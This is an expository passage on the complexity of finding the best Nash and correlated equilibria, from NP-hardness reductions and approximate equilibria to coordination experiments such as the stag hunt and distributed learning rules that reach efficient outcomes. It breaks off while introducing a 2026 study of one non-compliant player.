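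Despite its name, the minimum average-strong equilibrium need not be an equilibrium. In both examples a single player can still gain by deviating, so the plan works only if players tolerate such gains or can commit to it. Averaging gains also assumes that different players' payoffs can be compared. If we tripled the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the coin toss would no longer be the solution.

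The same calculation gives the exploitability-welfare frontier. Liu and colleagues consider only single players and the group of all players, and weight the gains of single players by w and the average gain of the whole group by 1 − w. When w is close to 1, the solution has low exploitability. Lowering w raises the total but makes the solution more exploitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, equal weights give the coin toss.

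## How hard it is to find the best equilibrium

The games so far have been small enough to solve by hand. In a larger two-player game, the main difficulty is knowing which strategies each player uses with positive probability. Once we guess these two sets, a linear program can maximise the players' total payoff, subject to the conditions that all strategies in a player's set give that player the same expected payoff and no other strategy gives more. But a player with n strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets. With 3 strategies each there are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of sets to try, and with 20 each there are about 1.1 trillion.

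An algorithm is fast, in the sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, used a single construction to prove this and several stronger results.

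### Turning a logical formula into a game

The construction starts from a formula such as

(x or y) and (not x or not y).

Each variable, here x and y, can be true or false. The *literals* are x, not x, y and not y, and each bracket is a *clause*. An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. This formula is true when exactly one of x and y is true. Deciding whether a formula with many variables and clauses can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

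Conitzer and Sandholm turn the formula into a game in which both players have the same strategies: one for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and a fallback. For a formula with n variables, each player's payoffs are as follows.

| The player chooses | The other player chooses | The player gets |
|---|---|---|
| A literal | The same literal, or one of another variable | 1 |
| A literal | Its negation | −2 |
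| A variable | A literal of that variable | 2 − n |
| A variable | A literal of another variable | 2 |
| A clause | A literal in that clause | 2 − n |
| A clause | A literal not in that clause | 2 |
| A literal, variable or clause | Anything except a literal | −2 |
| The fallback | The fallback | 0 |
| The fallback | Anything else | 1 |

The example has two variables and two clauses, so each player has nine strategies. The game stays small even when the formula has very many possible assignments. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, but each player has only 701 strategies.

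Suppose both players choose each literal of some assignment with equal probability. The table shows each strategy's payoff against an opponent who does this.

| Strategy | Opponent mixes x and not y (satisfies the formula) | Opponent mixes x and y (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| not x | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y | −0.5 | 1 |
| not y | 1 | −0.5 |
| Variable x or variable y | 1 | 1 |
| Clause (x or y) | 1 | 0 |
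| Clause (not x or not y) | 1 | 2 |
| Fallback | 1 | 1 |

If both players mix x and not-y, which is the satisfying assignment, neither can get more than 1 by switching strategies, so this is an equilibrium. Making both variables true breaks the second clause. If both players mix x and y, either can get 2 by choosing that clause instead, so this is not an equilibrium.

### What each kind of strategy does

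The players express an assignment by playing literals, and because contradictory literals give a payoff of −2, both have to express the same one.

The variable strategies make sure that no variable is missing. If the other player chooses literals of a certain variable with total probability p, the strategy for that variable pays

p(2 − n) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − np.

This is more than 1 if p is below 1/n. There are n variables, so the other player can prevent such a gain only by giving each variable a probability of exactly 1/n.

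The same payoff formula applies to a clause strategy, with p now the probability that the other player's literal is in the clause. If the assignment satisfies the clause, p is at least 1/n and the payoff is at most 1. Otherwise, p is 0 and the payoff is 2.

Both players using the fallback is an equilibrium for any formula, because a player who switches away gets −2 instead of 0. In every other equilibrium, both players choose only literals. When neither player uses the fallback, their total is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if both choose literals that do not contradict each other. If a player sometimes chose a variable or a clause, at least one of the two would therefore expect less than 1 when neither used the fallback, and would gain by switching to the fallback, which gives 1 in that case. Players also cannot mix literals with the fallback. If one player sometimes uses the fallback,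 the other does better by always using it, because it gives at least as much as any literal against literals and more against the fallback.

The game therefore has one equilibrium for each assignment that satisfies the formula, in which each player gets 1, and one more in which both use the fallback and get 0. Two assignments satisfy the example formula, so its game has three equilibria. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the only equilibrium is the one in which both use the fallback. So a fast way to find the best equilibrium would also be a fast way to solve formulas.

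It is easy to find the optimum of this game, because any two players who choose the same literal reach the highest possible total of 2, but it is hard to decide whether any equilibrium reaches that total. Using the egalitarian rule or the Nash product instead of adding up payoffs makes no difference here, since 1 each is better than 0 each under all three. Conitzer and Sandholm also conclude that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and whether it has a Pareto-efficient one.

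### Why no approximation factor is possible

An algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium with at least 1% of the best equilibrium's total would be just as useful for solving formulas. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the best total is 2. The fallback's total of 0 is less than 1% of that, so the algorithm would have to return a satisfying assignment. The same is true for 0.01% or any other fixed positive share.

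Ratios of totals are meaningful only if payoffs cannot be negative, so we replace 1 with n − 1, 2 with n, and both −2 and 2 − n with 0. We also give two players on the fallback a small positive amount d each. The same argument works with three or more variables. A satisfying assignment gives a total of 2(n − 1), and the fallback gives 2d. With n = 3 and d = 0.001, the good equilibrium's total is 2,000 times the fallback's, and lowering d makes this ratio as large as we like. *New complexity results about Nash equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2008) proves that no approximation is possible for several such goals unless P = NP.

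### Searching for approximate equilibria

The problem is easier if we allow approximate equilibria, in which each player could gain at most a small amount ε by deviating, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a search method for these equilibria that can also find ones with a high total payoff.

- Start from the best equilibrium, and draw k strategies at random from each player's mix.
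- Let each player choose evenly among their k draws instead. An average of k payoffs typically differs from the true average by less than 1/√k.
- If k is about log n/ε², the error is below ε for all n strategies of both players at once, at least for some draws. These draws give an approximate equilibrium with almost the same total.
- An algorithm doesn't know the best equilibrium, but it can try every possible set of k draws for each player.

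The running time is roughly n to the power log n/ε². Computer scientists call this *quasi-polynomial* because the exponent grows slowly with n. Ignoring ε, a game with 1,000 strategies takes about 1000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every set of one player's strategies. With ε = 0.1 the exponent is a hundred times larger, so the method matters only for theory.

If the total does not matter, a much faster method achieves a tolerance of 1/2. It starts with any strategy for the row player, then finds the column player's best reply to it and the row player's best reply to that. The row player mixes their two strategies evenly, and the column player always uses their reply. Each player is playing a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*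 (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best polynomial-time algorithm for two players now achieves a tolerance of about 0.31.

*Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) cites a result of Czumaj and colleagues that turns any polynomial-time algorithm for a given tolerance into one for any slightly larger tolerance that also reaches a constant fraction of the best total. Applied to the 0.31 algorithm, this guarantees a share of the best total for any tolerance above 0.31, but coming close to all of it is harder.

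### Evidence that the search cannot be much faster

Hazan and Krauthgamer linked the problem to finding a *hidden clique*. Someone tosses a coin for each pair of n points to decide whether to link them, then secretly picks a small group of points and links them all to each other. No known algorithm finds the group in polynomial time if it has only a few times log n members. In the corresponding game, each player chooses a point, and in an equilibrium with a high total, both players spread their choices evenly over the hidden group. For some small constant tolerance, finding an approximate equilibrium with a near-best total is therefore at least as hard as finding the group. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) extends this to every tolerance below 1/2.

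Two later results assume the *exponential time hypothesis*, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some positive c, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three literals each. Under this hypothesis, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved that finding approximate equilibria with near-best totals takes almost as long as the search of Lipton and colleagues, if the tolerance is small enough. Deligkas and colleagues proved a slightly stronger bound, for tolerances up to nearly 1/8.

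The proof by Deligkas and colleagues uses a game in which a referee asks each of two partners a random question, which the other cannot see, and pays both if their answers fit together. Earlier work had shown how to translate a formula into such questions so that estimating the partners' best chance of success is hard. Deligkas and colleagues replace the referee with an ordinary two-player game. Each player chooses both a question and an answer, and an added zero-sum game lets the opponent gain if a player favours some questions over others. In every approximate equilibrium the questions are therefore almost uniformly random, and we can work out from the total payoff how often the answers fit.

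The exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) time, as the blog Computational Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An Anthropic model independently found an algorithm that also refutes the hypothesis, which the company published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

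The two lower bounds therefore no longer follow from their stated assumption, but the translations from formulas to games are still valid. We can instead assume the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT takes time 2^(n/(log n)^c) for some constant c. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because they shorten the exponent by less than a power of log n. The argument of Deligkas and colleagues then still gives a lower bound of n^(log n) on the running time, up to factors of log log n in the exponent, which their original bound also ignored. The new algorithms also make no practical difference. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

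*Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* (2018) gives further evidence without relying on such a hypothesis. It proves that no algorithm for approximate equilibria built on a powerful family of convex relaxations can be much faster than the quasi-polynomial search. These relaxations replace a hard problem with an easier one whose solutions include the original ones.

### Three or more players

With two players, the conditions for an equilibrium are linear once we know which strategies the players use. With three, a player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions are polynomial equations. Their only solutions may be irrational, so an algorithm cannot write them as fractions.

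Bilò and Mavronicolas proved in 2016 that deciding whether a game with three or more players has an equilibrium above a given total is *∃ℝ-complete*. This means it is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and probably harder.

Finding an approximate equilibrium also gets harder with more players, even if we do not require a high total payoff. Deng and colleagues report that the best known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a tolerance of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three, and that the guarantee approaches 1, which every strategy profile meets, as the number of players grows.

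They also show that this trend is probably unavoidable. For every tolerance below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. The proof turns an ordinary game into one with many more players, in which the average payoff is low in every outcome. Unless the players' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could get a payoff close to 1 by changing strategy.

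This result assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis for *PPAD*, a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Deng and colleagues note that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict the hypothesis, because its usual formulation already allows for the small savings these algorithms achieve.

### Correlated equilibria in games with many players

We can solve the linear program for the best correlated equilibrium quickly when we have the full payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. Researchers therefore study *succinct games*, in which a short rule determines the payoffs.

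For example, a Max-k-Cut game with 100 players and two colours has at most 4,950 links but 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings. Players can easily find some equilibrium by switching colours one at a time whenever they gain. Each switch raises the total payoff by at least 2, and the total is at most 9,900, so they reach an equilibrium after at most 4,950 switches. Every player then has a different colour from at least half of their neighbours, so the total payoff is at least half the optimum.

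Finding the best equilibrium is much harder. The optimum of this game is an equilibrium, so it is also the best correlated equilibrium. To find it, we would have to split a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved in 2008 that *some* correlated equilibrium is easy to find in a wide range of succinct games, but that finding the best one is typically NP-hard. Barman and Ligett (2015) showed that in general succinct games, it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. The two-colour game is therefore special in that players can easily reach half of the optimum.

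### Networks that resemble trees

The best equilibrium is easier to find if players affect each other only locally. Suppose the 100 players stand in a line and each is linked only to the players next to them. We can go along the line and record, for each colour of the current player, the highest total so far. Each new player requires four comparisons, one for each combination of their colour and the previous player's, so we need about 400 steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

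The same idea works for networks that branch like a tree, and for networks that are close to a tree. A network's *treewidth* measures how close it is to a tree. Trees have a treewidth of 1, and a group of n players who are all linked to each other has a treewidth of n − 1. For treewidth w and two strategies per player, the calculation tracks up to 2^(w+1) strategy combinations at a time.

| Treewidth | Combinations to track |
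|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 10 | 2,048 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million |
| 50 | about 2.3 quadrillion |

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find the best correlated equilibrium in games where each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours and the network of neighbours is tree-like. Their linear program uses probabilities only for small overlapping groups of players, not for all outcomes. The tree-like network ensures that these probabilities fit together into one distribution.

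Liu and colleagues give a similar algorithm for computing the minimum average-strong equilibrium and the exploitability-welfare frontier. They link two players in the network if some player's payoff depends on both of their choices. The algorithm simulates a contest between a mediator, who proposes a plan, and a deviator, who looks for the group with the most to gain by abandoning it. Each side repeatedly responds to the other's past choices, and the network's tree-like structure makes each response quick to compute.

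Liu and colleagues also proved that the running time must grow exponentially with the treewidth, but their proof assumes a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis that is now known to be false too. Their proof that the general problem is NP-hard does not depend on that assumption. Because the treewidth is always less than the number of players, an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with both would imply P = NP.

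### How many rounds learners need

Players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium by playing repeatedly and learning, without a mediator or a linear program. A player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. If both players' average regret is close to zero, the frequencies with which they played each pair of strategies form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

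Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, asked how many rounds learners need for the total payoff to be near the best as well. The players randomise independently in each round, so T rounds produce a mixture of at most T independent plans, called a *T-sparse* mixture.

A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The mediator's plan in Aumann's game is 2-sparse. With probability 1/3 the row driver goes straight and the column driver swerves, and with probability 2/3 the row driver swerves while the column driver tosses a coin to decide. In a game with n strategies per player, every distribution is n-sparse, because it can be written with one plan for each of the row player's strategies.

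The best 1-sparse equilibrium is therefore NP-hard to find, while a linear program finds the best n-sparse one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a near-best T-sparse equilibrium when T is n to any power below 1, such as n^0.99. Polynomial-time learners therefore need roughly as many rounds as they have strategies to guarantee a near-best equilibrium, even if they know the whole game and coordinate their learning.

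The proof extends Gilboa and Zemel's, which turns a network into a game where a good equilibrium can be used to find a large clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other. Anagnostides and colleagues show how to use a near-best T-sparse equilibrium to find a clique at most 2T times smaller than the largest. Finding a clique within a factor of n^0.99 of the largest is already NP-hard.

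The theorem applies only when the allowed errors in exploitability and total payoff shrink like a power of 1/n. For constant errors, NP-hardness is unlikely because the quasi-polynomial search solves the problem. But if hidden cliques are as hard to find as researchers believe, finding a near-best equilibrium with any constant number of rounds still takes time n^(log n).

### Games in which players take turns

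Most real games, such as chess or a negotiation, have several moves. Game theorists describe them as a tree, called the *extensive form*, in which each branching point is a player's decision or a chance event. A strategy specifies what the player would do at each of their decision points. With 20 decision points and two options at each, a player has about a million strategies, so the payoff table can be exponentially larger than the tree.

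A mediator can then give advice in different ways. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) classifies how hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium with a given total exists. The table shows the results for games with chance events and any number of players, in which players never forget what they have seen and done.

| What the mediator does | Difficulty |
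|---|---|
| No mediator (Nash equilibrium) | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Gives each player a complete strategy at the start | PSPACE-hard |
| Gives a recommendation at each decision point | NP-complete |
| Either kind of advice, but players decide beforehand whether to follow it | NP-complete |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, including those in ∃ℝ. When the mediator gives complete strategies at the start, the best correlated equilibrium is at least as hard to find as the best Nash equilibrium, and harder unless ∃ℝ and PSPACE are the same. In games with a payoff table, the order is reversed.

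One reason is that the best plan can be too long to write down. Cheval and colleagues construct games with small trees in which every best plan of this type randomises over exponentially many outcomes. Their construction needs chance events. With two players and no chance events, the problem is easy if the mediator gives advice at each decision point.

In some games, even one correlated equilibrium is hard to find. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that when players choose from continuous sets of strategies described by linear constraints, finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result applies when the algorithm must list the outcomes the mediator uses, and it holds for lists of any polynomial length. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi,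 Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves the same hardness for games with shared constraints, such as auctions where each bidder's spending depends on the others' bids. In those games, the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard to find.

### Worst cases and typical games

An NP-hardness result means that any fast algorithm must fail on some games. It does not show how common those games are or whether a particular game is difficult.

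The games that Conitzer and Sandholm construct are hard because their good equilibria use many strategies, one for each variable. Equilibria that use few strategies are easier to find. Finding the best pure equilibrium of a two-player game with 1,000 strategies each requires checking a million outcomes. If each player has 100 strategies and uses at most two of them, there are 5,050 possible sets per player and about 25 million pairs of sets, and each pair requires solving a very small linear program.

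Other games have a structure that makes the best equilibrium easy to find. In road networks with very many drivers, any equilibrium is the best one, and standard methods find it quickly even in a large city because the potential function is convex.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, point out that an equilibrium can be hard to find even when every equilibrium has the highest possible total. This can happen in games with three or more players where the payoffs in every outcome add up to the same number. They also show that if a smoothness argument, the method behind many bounds on the price of anarchy, proves that every equilibrium is close to the optimum, then simple learning rules quickly reach an outcome in which almost no player could gain much by deviating. This result covers many games with a large number of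 players, such as some auctions and votes, in which each person has little influence on the others.

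## Which equilibrium players actually reach

Players may fail to reach the best equilibrium even when they all know which one it is, because each must choose without knowing what the others will do.

### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discussion of the origins of the social contract. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version below, a hare is always worth 3.

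| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, with a total payoff of 8, and for both to hunt hare, with a total of 6. The stag equilibrium has the highest total payoff of any outcome, so the price of stability is 1. Unlike at the optimum of the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by switching alone. The stag equilibrium also payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium, because each hunter gets more in it.

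Hunting stag is still risky. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, stag has an expected payoff of 4q and hare a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if q is above 75%. If both choose stag with probability 75%, they are in a mixed equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 3.

If the hunters adjust to what they have seen each other do, the outcome depends on whether each initially expects the other to choose stag more than 75% of the time. Two hunters who each expect the other to choose stag 80% of the time will both choose stag, which confirms their expectations. At 70%, both will choose hare, although each thinks the other will probably hunt stag.

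### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced a measure of this risk in 1988. For each equilibrium, the measure is the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product *risk-dominates* the other.

A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant. In symmetric games with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who chooses by coin toss. Here stag gives 2 on average and hare gives 3.

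Harsanyi and Selten's own theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so it predicts that both hunters choose stag.

Risk dominance does not require comparing payoffs between players. In the Left–Right game, the two players would lose 5 and 1 by deviating alone from Left, and 2 and 3 by deviating alone from Right. The products of these losses are 5 and 6, so Right risk-dominates even though Left has the higher total payoff. Tripling the column player's payoffs triples both products, so Right still risk-dominates.

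It also leaves out the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. Suppose each hunter got an extra 2 whenever the other hunted hare. Their payoffs from both hunting hare would then total 10, making that the best equilibrium, but every loss from deviating would be the same as before. If players respond only to their own gains from switching, they will behave the same way in both versions, even though the best equilibrium is different.

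### Rare mistakes

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied players who adapt to each other but occasionally make mistakes. In coordination games with two strategies, such as the stag hunt, play in their models tends towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Suppose ten hunters play repeatedly, each time with a random partner from the group. Everyone chooses the better reply to what the other nine did in the last round, but makes a mistake 5% of the time. If everyone is hunting stag and three hunters switch to hare by mistake, each of the remaining seven sees that only six of the other nine (67%) hunted stag. This is below the threshold, so the seven switch to hare, and a round later everyone hunts hare. Returning to stag takes eight mistakes in the same round. Three or more mistakes happen about once in 87 rounds and eight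 or more about once in 600 million rounds, so the group hunts hare nearly all the time.

Young's method generalises this calculation. Each change from one state to another has a *resistance* r, which means that its probability shrinks like εʳ as the mistake rate ε approaches 0 (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025, *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*). In the example, the resistance is 3 from stag to hare and 8 from hare to stag. Each state's score is the smallest total resistance of any set of moves that leads there from every other state. If ε is small, the process spends almost all its time in the states with the lowest score, which are called *stochastically stable*.

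However, the long run can be very long. With 100 hunters and the same 5% mistake rate, about 25 have to make a mistake in the same round to end the stag hunt, which happens about once in 50 billion rounds. In practice, a large group that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so, and its starting point matters more than risk dominance.

### Experiments on minimum effort

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a stag hunt with more players and more choices. Crawford (1991) describes the experiment in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. Each student's payoff in dollars was

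0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. If everyone chooses the same effort level, nobody gains by deviating, so there are seven pure-strategy equilibria. Everyone gets $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A student who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

Raising effort by one level costs a student 10 cents. It returns 20 cents, but only if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that is above 50%. With one partner, the student needs to be more than 50% sure of that person. In a group of 15, the student needs to be about 95% sure of each of the 14 others, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49.

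The students played the game in three stages.

| Stage | Cost per level of effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cents | After a wide spread of initial choices, 72% reached the lowest level within ten rounds |
| Second | Nothing | 84% chose the highest level at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round |
| Third | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest level within five rounds |

In the second stage, choosing the highest effort never pays less than choosing a lower one, so it carries no risk. By the fifth round nearly everyone was choosing 7, but they did not stay there once effort cost money again. A group of 15 earns $10.50 a round at the lowest level, which is the worst of the pure equilibria, compared with $19.50 at the highest.

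Some of the students then played the same game in pairs. Pairs who stayed together mostly settled on the highest effort, 7, although the same people had just settled on the lowest effort in a large group. According to Crawford, most people see choosing 7 as sensible in a small group and too risky in a large one. Players in a fixed pair also have more reason to choose a high effort than players in a large group, since a single partner may respond to it in the next round.

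### Group size and communication in later experiments

Later experiments confirmed that large groups whose members cannot talk almost never coordinate on high effort, and that repetition alone does not help. People who chose more than the minimum tend to lower their effort to match it in the following rounds, whatever the stakes and however many rounds remain.

Communication often helps players reach the better equilibrium in the stag hunt. In one experiment, one player could send the other a written signal about their intended choice. Most pairs then reached the better equilibrium, and how strongly risk dominance favoured the other one made little difference. Without signals, pairs usually ended up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The same experiment included a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders generally announced that they would cooperate, but usually neither they nor the recipients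 did. A hunter who announces stag and expects to be believed does best to hunt stag, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who promises to cooperate and expects to be believed does best to break the promise, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0.6.

Large groups can also succeed if people can choose whom to interact with. When experimenters allowed this, groups reached full efficiency whatever their size, and total payoffs were 40% to 60% higher than without the choice. Players who put in high effort excluded those who did not, and the excluded players learned to put in more effort. Competition between groups and closeness among members also raise effort. The effect of closeness seems to come mainly from what members expect each other to do, and less from concern for each other's payoffs.

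Economists disagree about how common coordination failure is. Some list it among the basic findings of experimental game theory, while others conclude from the whole body of experiments that it is the exception. Coordination was especially hard in Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, because one cautious person in fifteen could make everyone else's extra effort useless.

### A learning rule that finds the optimum

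Machines can follow any learning rule their designer chooses. In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so the setting that gives one turbine the most power may lower the farm's total. Engineers do not know exactly how the turbines affect each other, so they would like a *completely uncoupled* rule, which each turbine can follow using only its own past settings and power output.

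*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011; journal version 2014) presents a completely uncoupled rule that leads to the optimum, whether or not the optimum is an equilibrium. Payoffs must be at least 0 and below 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, either content or discontent. A small number ε sets how much the players experiment, and c is a constant at least as large as the number of players.

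1. A content player repeats the benchmark action, but with the tiny probability εᶜ tries another one at random. A discontent player picks any action at random.
2. If a content player's action and payoff both match the benchmarks, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the player looks at the new payoff u. With probability ε^(1−u) the player becomes content and takes the new action and payoff as benchmarks. If not, the player is discontent and continues searching.

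To apply the rule to the running prisoner's dilemma, we halve the payoffs to keep them below 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 0.3, a lone defector gets 0.5, and mutual defection gives each player 0.1. Suppose both players are content with mutual cooperation, and one experiments by defecting. The other player's payoff falls to 0, so that player almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. The defector could keep the gain with probability ε^0.5, but the other player's random choices soon change the defector's payoff too, and both end up choosing at random.

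The same thing happens after an experiment in any other outcome, so every outcome is about equally hard to leave. What differs is how easily the players settle there. Both have to accept their payoffs, which has a probability proportional to

ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2−W).

This is highest for the outcome with the highest total payoff W. The share of time the players spend in an outcome is therefore roughly proportional to (1/ε)ᵂ. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 2, this gives the following shares.

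| ε | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates | Rounds between one player's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 55% | 44% | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% | 10²⁴ |

The share of cooperation approaches 100% as ε approaches 0, as Marden and colleagues proved for all games that meet one condition. But as ε shrinks, the players wait longer before anyone tries something new. No real system would reach that limit in a game like this, where the best total is only slightly higher than the next.

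The condition, *interdependence*, is that however the players are divided into two groups, each group can change the payoff of someone in the other. The stag hunt above fails this test, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. If one of two hare hunters tries stag, the other notices nothing and remains content. The first becomes discontent, searches and usually goes back to hare. Reaching the stag equilibrium takes experiments by both hunters at nearly the same time, but a single experiment is enough to end it, so the rule would keep the hunters on hare.

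### A rule that prefers equilibria

*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010; journal version 2012) presents a related rule that settles on equilibria. The rule adds two moods, watchful and hopeful, and the paper uses a commuter to illustrate it.

- A content commuter usually takes the same route and sometimes tries another. If the new route is faster, the commuter may adopt it, and the chance of this rises with the time saved. If it is slower, the commuter goes back to the old route.
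- If the usual route gets slower through no choice of the commuter's, the commuter becomes watchful and waits another day. If it is still slower, the commuter becomes discontent.
- If the usual route gets faster, the commuter becomes hopeful. If it is still faster the next day, the commuter is content and expects the new travel time from then on.
- A discontent commuter tries routes at random, and is more likely to settle on one the faster it is.

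If some player could gain by deviating, a single successful experiment is enough to move the players away from the outcome. At an equilibrium, an experiment brings no gain, so the player returns to the old action before anyone else becomes discontent. Leaving an equilibrium therefore takes two experiments close together. For small ε the players spend most of their time in equilibria, and among these they settle most easily on the one with the highest total. Pradelski and Young prove that in every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, the rule leads to a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

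They test this on a coordination game in which both players get 40 if they choose A and 50 if they choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. A is risk-dominant, because a player who leaves it alone loses 30, while one who leaves B alone loses only 20, so the processes with rare mistakes would lead to A. Under their rule, both equilibria take two experiments to leave. With the acceptance probabilities in their example, two discontent players settle on B with a probability of order ε^0.10 and on A with a probability of order ε^0.12, so their rule leads to B.

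In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule leads to mutual defection, the only equilibrium, while the rule of Marden and colleagues leads to mutual cooperation.

When a game has no pure equilibrium, Pradelski and Young's rule leads to a compromise between total payoff and stability. They give an example with these payoffs.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total W | Exploitability S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
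| A, B | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B, A | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| B, B | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

The players settle on the outcome with the highest W − rS. The weight r depends on how strongly the size of a gain affects whether players adopt an experiment, compared with how strongly the level of a payoff affects whether they end a search. If r is below 3.25, they settle on (A, A). If r is between 3.25 and 5.67, they settle on (B, A). Above 5.67, they settle on (B, B), which has half the total payoff of (A, A) but the smallest temptation to deviate.

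Both rules treat payoffs as comparable between players, because the probability of accepting a payoff depends on its size. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles that player's weight in the total. Both rules guarantee only that players will spend most rounds in the favoured outcome. Pradelski and Young cite a proof that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can make play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

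### One player who does not follow the rule

Marden and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everyone follows the rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine what happens if one player does not. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0.

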